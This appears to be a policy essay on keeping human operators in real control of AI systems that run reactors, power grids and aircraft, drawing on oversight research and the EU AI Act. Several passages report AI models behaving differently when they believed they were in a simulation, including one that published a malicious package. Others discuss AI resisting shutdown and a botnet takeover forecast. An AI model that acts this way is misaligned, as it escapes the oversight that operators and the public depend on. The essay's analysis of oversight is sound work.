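Power cuts can kill people. Texas attributed 246 deaths, most of them from cold, to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of people lost power. An operator who suspects an AI system has good reason to hesitate if stopping it would cause a blackout in January.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the argument to AI companies, saying that they are reluctant to turn off systems that earn them money and have explained away earlier warning signs. The events of 2026 partly contradict this. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and OpenAI locked away the model that drove the Hugging Face attack and delayed some training. But those were internal tests and unreleased models with no customers depending on them, and withdrawing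 a product that hospitals and utilities were using would be a harder test.

Operators rarely need to stop everything. The grid has to survive the sudden loss of any one large plant, so tripping a single reactor costs relatively little. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for three days loses 72,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $3 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. An operator who seriously suspects the AI system running a reactor should therefore usually trip it. This reasoning holds as long as different plants use different systems. If the same AI ran every American reactor, a suspicion about one would apply to all of them, and together they supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

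### After years of good performance

Suppose an AI system has run the ordinary controls at 20 plants for five years without a serious error, and the owner asks the regulator for permission to drop the night crews. A licensed operator on one of those crews can refuse an unsafe order, but that power doesn't apply here because nobody is giving her such an order. She can object during the public comment period, as anyone can, but if the regulator approves the request, her job ends lawfully.

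Five years without a serious error at twenty plants would be limited evidence of safety. From those 100 plant-years, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident only that serious errors happen less than about three times per 100 plant-years. The NRC's usual benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one event in 10,000 years of operation, and showing that a plant meets it from experience alone would take about 30,000 plant-years without a failure. A regulator would have to get the rest of its evidence by analysing the design, which is difficult for software that learned its behaviour from data.

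Relying on the statistics also means assuming that the system will keep behaving as it has so far, and the 2026 incidents give some reason to doubt that. Anthropic found that its models' behavior depended partly on whether they thought their surroundings were real. One model noted that publishing a malicious package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were affecting real people. An AI system that has behaved well for five years in ordinary conditions may behave differently if it thinks it is in a different situation.

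Still, people come to trust an automated system with a good record, even if that record wouldn't satisfy a statistician. A good record also weakens the ordinary safety argument for keeping a human operator, who has less to correct when errors are rarer. Regulators have already begun to require less of operators where they trust the machine, as with reactors that need no operator action and drones whose supervisors need no pilot certificate. Each reduction can be reasonable, but a series of them can leave nobody who could run the system by hand.

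Sceptics can point out that removing operators takes years of public argument and that unions fight it, as with the proposal for smaller airline crews. They might also argue, less convincingly, that a country that regretted removing its operators could bring them back. A legislature could restore a staffing rule in a week if it were frightened enough, but training a reactor operator takes around two years, and longer if the instructors have retired and the company has scrapped the simulator.

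There may also be no obvious moment to reconsider how much control people have handed to an AI system. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two things that would make such a system hard to stop: a rapid gain in power and people's failure to notice it until too late. Faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres would, according to the essay, help only slightly with the first. A crew that keeps working after the AI has become reliable helps a little with the second, if its members still understand the plant well enough to see how much they have handed over.

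### A takeover that needs no plant

The discussion above assumes that an AI system would want to seize reactors, aircraft or the grid, but it might not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would not require the cooperation of a reactor operator or a pilot. This is one person's forecast, however, and Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

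People who run power stations would have some leverage, because the hijacked computers would still need electricity. But to use it, they would have to black out their own customers, and data centres with backup generators would be among the last places to lose power. An AI system that depended on the grid would also have good reason to leave the grid's operators alone. Ruth could keep working her shifts, with a clear view of the reactor and a working trip switch, and never see anything at the plant that called for using it.

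## Which rules would keep operators' control real?

Legislators worried about automated decisions often require a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that require such oversight of government software. Almost all of them rely on people being able to oversee an algorithm, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't.

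Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having an employee approve the output without scrutiny. Another 14 rely on the employee's discretion to overrule the software. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

People misuse their discretion both when they accept software's advice and when they overrule it. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, frequently to detain someone the software recommended releasing. Explaining the software's reasoning can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their software's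 errors.

Green also argues that oversight rules make bad software easier to adopt. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using any algorithm that it trusts only when people frequently correct it.

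His remedy is to put the burden of proof on the agency. It would have to justify the software in a written report and show by experiment that the proposed overseers can do their job, testing ordinary volunteers first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency used the software, and the agency would keep monitoring how people used it.

Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where an overseer may never learn whether her decision was right. A reactor operator usually sees within minutes whether the pressure has fallen, so she may well be a better overseer. But the same burden of proof seems right for control rooms.

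In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that software is inflexible and people are flexible, adds a person, and expects the strengths of both. But the person can just as easily slow the software down and then defer to it.

One proposal is that regulators should state what the person is for. Someone sitting in an automated truck might be there to correct its errors, to preserve a driver's job, or to take the blame as a "liability sponge". Only a person who is there to correct errors needs good brakes. Once the role is clear, regulators should write rules for the person, the machine and the organisation together.

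American railway rules, for example, require designers of automatic train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, warn her before she has to act, and tell her what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

### A rule for each condition

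A regulator who wanted operators to be able to correct or stop an AI system could write one rule for each of the five conditions for real control.

A rule on independent information would require enough instruments that bypass the AI to show whether the plant, aircraft or network is safe. The NRC has had a similar policy since 1993 for reactors with digital protection systems, which calls for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and different enough not to share its faults. On the grid, a separate screen could show frequency, voltage and the flow on the most important lines, using data directly from the substations. An inspector could test this by blanking the AI's displays in a simulator and asking the crew to describe the state of the system.

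A rule on time would compare how long operators have to respond with how long they take. Suppose a bad instruction from an AI dispatcher could dangerously overload a line within 12 minutes, and the slowest crew in a test needs nine minutes to notice, work out the cause and redirect the power, leaving a margin of three minutes. If the regulator wanted a larger margin, the company could run the line at a lower load or automatically limit what the AI may do to it. Response time has to be measured from the start of the fault because operators need time to notice it. NRC guidance on fires already takes roughly this approach to operators' manual actions. It calls for a demonstration that operators can complete them in time, with a margin for uncertainty.

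To keep their skills, operators need some examinations with the automation switched off and others in which it stays on but makes errors. The NRC's yearly operating tests for reactor crews are a good model, and NERC could adopt similar tests for grid operators. Examiners should vary the faults so that crews can't prepare for only a few familiar ones. Green mentions a promising technique for everyday work, in which people record their own decision before they see the software's. A grid operator could do this when deciding at noon whether to start a gas plant for the evening, but not during an emergency.

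To use their authority, operators need legal protection for mistakes they make in good faith, and the existing federal rule for nuclear workers is weakest on this point. Crootof and colleagues give an example from medicine. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors may overrule the score, but they risk prosecution for overprescribing if they do, so many probably won't.

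A better rule for control rooms would forbid any penalty for an honest decision to stop the AI, but require a prompt report afterwards and retraining after repeated mistakes. The protection would not cover deliberate misuse, such as shutting down a plant to win a pay dispute. Some agencies make employees get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm, which would defeat the purpose here. The rule should also name one person on each shift who can disconnect the AI without asking permission. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors specialists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that when remote teams share a plant, unclear responsibilities can lead to hesitation or conflicting actions.

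The override needs regular trials, which should include the work people must do once the AI is off. NERC already requires grid companies to test each year that they can switch to backup arrangements if they lose their main control centre, and to run on them for at least two hours. A company could also run without its AI dispatcher during this test. It would learn how hard it is to manage without the AI, and would notice if this was getting harder because it had let too many people go. The first trials should take place on days with mild weather, with the hard cases practised in a simulator.

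A trial in which the AI cooperates in handing over control shows little about what would happen if it resisted. Some models have also behaved differently when they classified their surroundings as simulated. The disconnect switch therefore has to work without the AI's cooperation, and engineers should test it separately.

### How to test a crew

Nuclear regulators have a method, called integrated system validation, for testing people and equipment together. Morrow and Hughes Green describe the steps that lead up to it. The company lists what the plant has to do and decides which functions belong to people, automation or passive features. It works out what the operators must notice, decide and do, then designs the displays, procedures and staffing around those tasks. In the validation itself, it puts crews through realistic normal and abnormal events and checks that their workload and performance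 stay within acceptable limits. NuScale tested three-person crews this way in simulator trials.

The method can expose a bad staffing plan before anyone builds the plant. If three operators can handle a failure at one reactor but lose track when four fail together, the company can add a fourth operator, automate a task or redesign the alarms. A regulator should insist on some events that the company did not choose, including wrong advice from the AI.

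Such validation tests are good at finding crews that are overwhelmed, but they are poor at proving that a crew almost never fails. If crews succeed in 29 independent trials out of 29, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. To show a success rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, it would need 299 successes in a row. Six crews could complete 30 trials in five sessions each, but 300 trials would take 50 sessions each, and repeated trials of the same crew aren't really independent.

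### What to measure afterwards

The regulator could keep collecting evidence once the system was running. A count of overrides would mean little by itself, because operators should nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right. Green notes that some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping.

It would be more useful to know how many errors operators catch and how often they replace a sound decision with a worse one. Records don't include errors that nobody noticed, so testers have to plant known ones. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. A grid company could plant bad recommendations in its AI's output, provided that the software couldn't carry them out and the operator was told they were fake before acting on them.

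Suppose operators catch 140 of 200 planted errors in a year, a detection rate of 70 per cent. Over the same period they harmfully reverse 10 of the AI's 50,000 sound decisions, or 0.02 per cent. By the same break-even test as before, with both kinds of mistake equally harmful, the operators reduce harm as long as

AI error rate > 0.0002 ÷ (0.7 + 0.0002)

which is about 1 in 3,500. With only ten harmful reversals to go on, the true threshold could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 7,000. Even a rough figure like this would be better than none.

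### Europe's human-oversight law

The current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

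These provisions cover authority and the override fairly well. They don't expressly require instruments independent of the AI or a minimum response time, although a court might decide that effective oversight requires both. Grid dispatch also has no safe state in which to halt. The Act calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak remedy if warnings work no better than they did on the students Skitka tested.

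Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The company using the AI mostly had to follow the provider's instructions, and had no duty to train the overseer. The final Act is better in this respect because companies using high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. This requirement is still much vaguer than an operating test on a simulator.

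The law reaches less of the infrastructure than one might expect. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions that an AI system must meet to fall into the critical-infrastructure category:

- its intended use is as a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm;
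- it helps run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity;
- the organisation using it is one that its government has officially designated as critical.

Software that looks for anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures would count as high-risk, but software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid would not if other systems handle the core safety functions. Yet a bad forecast can leave an operator with no gas plant running on a hot evening, and Article 14 would not help the operator question the forecast. Aircraft come mainly under separate EU aviation rules, where EASA's grading of AI by how much authority humans keep is more relevant.

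A July 2026 amendment may narrow the category further. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends. Systems meant solely for automation or "performance optimisation" don't qualify, so a company selling an AI dispatcher would have a reason to describe it as an optimiser.

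The same amendment delayed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which are good reasons not to enforce rules that companies can't yet follow. But McCann FitzGerald adds that systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline in 2030 for public authorities. A private grid company that installs its AI in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years.

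### What it would cost

The cost of extra practice depends greatly on the size of the system. Giving all 8,600 American power distributors and dispatchers another 40 hours a year, at $75 an hour, would cost about $26 million. Americans buy roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so this comes to less than a cent per megawatt-hour. Simulators and instructors might double or triple the cost, but it would still be trivial.

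A second airline pilot also adds little to the cost per passenger. A first officer who costs $250,000 a year and flies 900 hours costs about $280 an hour, or less than $2 an hour for each of 150 passengers. But a conventional crew for a 5-megawatt reactor could cost more than the reactor's electricity is worth. In that case, the money may be better spent on a design that needs fewer people, or on a crew that runs several reactors and has passed a test in which several fail at once.

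### Harmful interventions and passive design

People who distrust automation can cause accidents by avoiding it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its navigation system had so many glitches that the captain often used a manual backup mode, which turned off built-in safeguards. Rules that require manual practice should therefore also require protective equipment to stay on, except in a simulator.

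A regulator can also limit the damage from bad interventions by making some interventions easier than others. Reactor operators can already start a protective action at any time, but the design makes it hard to interrupt one. An operator who distrusts an AI system needs a similarly easy way to reduce its authority, but not an easy way to switch off the relays or the emergency pumps.

Many engineers would rely on passive design instead of people. The case for this is strong for radiation, and it fits Green's view that fixing an unsafe machine is more important than having someone oversee it.

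But it leaves open who controls the power supply, and who copes if the designers were wrong. Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish plants where operators can only shut the reactor down from plants where they are expected to step in when something unforeseen happens. A short examination and a reliable switch may be enough for the first kind. In the second, the company is relying on the operator's judgement, so it should have to train and test her for it, whatever the reactor's physics. A company shouldn't be allowed to give an operator the lighter examination and then name her as the person who will handle unforeseen events.

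### Where a licensed person is worth keeping

The case for a licensed human is strongest where there is time to think, where a mistaken intervention would do little harm, or where somebody might give an improper order. Other checks work better for tasks that require speed or repetition.

| Task | Most suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a fault in the first seconds | Protection equipment with fixed logic | Nobody can react in time |
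| Checking thousands of routine AI instructions | Separate software with hard limits, plus audits | People miss rare errors |
| Stopping a reactor on suspicion | Licensed operator with an independent switch | An unnecessary trip costs relatively little |
| Restarting it afterwards | Licensed operator's consent | She has time to think and can refuse a manager |
| Diverting a flight or exceeding a plant's limits | Licensed person, with advice from software | The situation may be one that nobody planned for |
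| Deciding how many reactors one person watches | Regulator, using crew tests | An operator can't repair a bad staffing plan |
| Approving a neural network for control | Engineers and independent evaluators | Skill at the controls reveals little about how it will behave |

Several of these checks depend on people who don't need an operator licence today, such as the engineer who sets the AI's limits or the manager who approves an update. Regulators could license them too. An engineer who had to sign off on the limits could refuse to do so, and she could lose her licence for signing carelessly, so she would be accountable for a decision she controlled.
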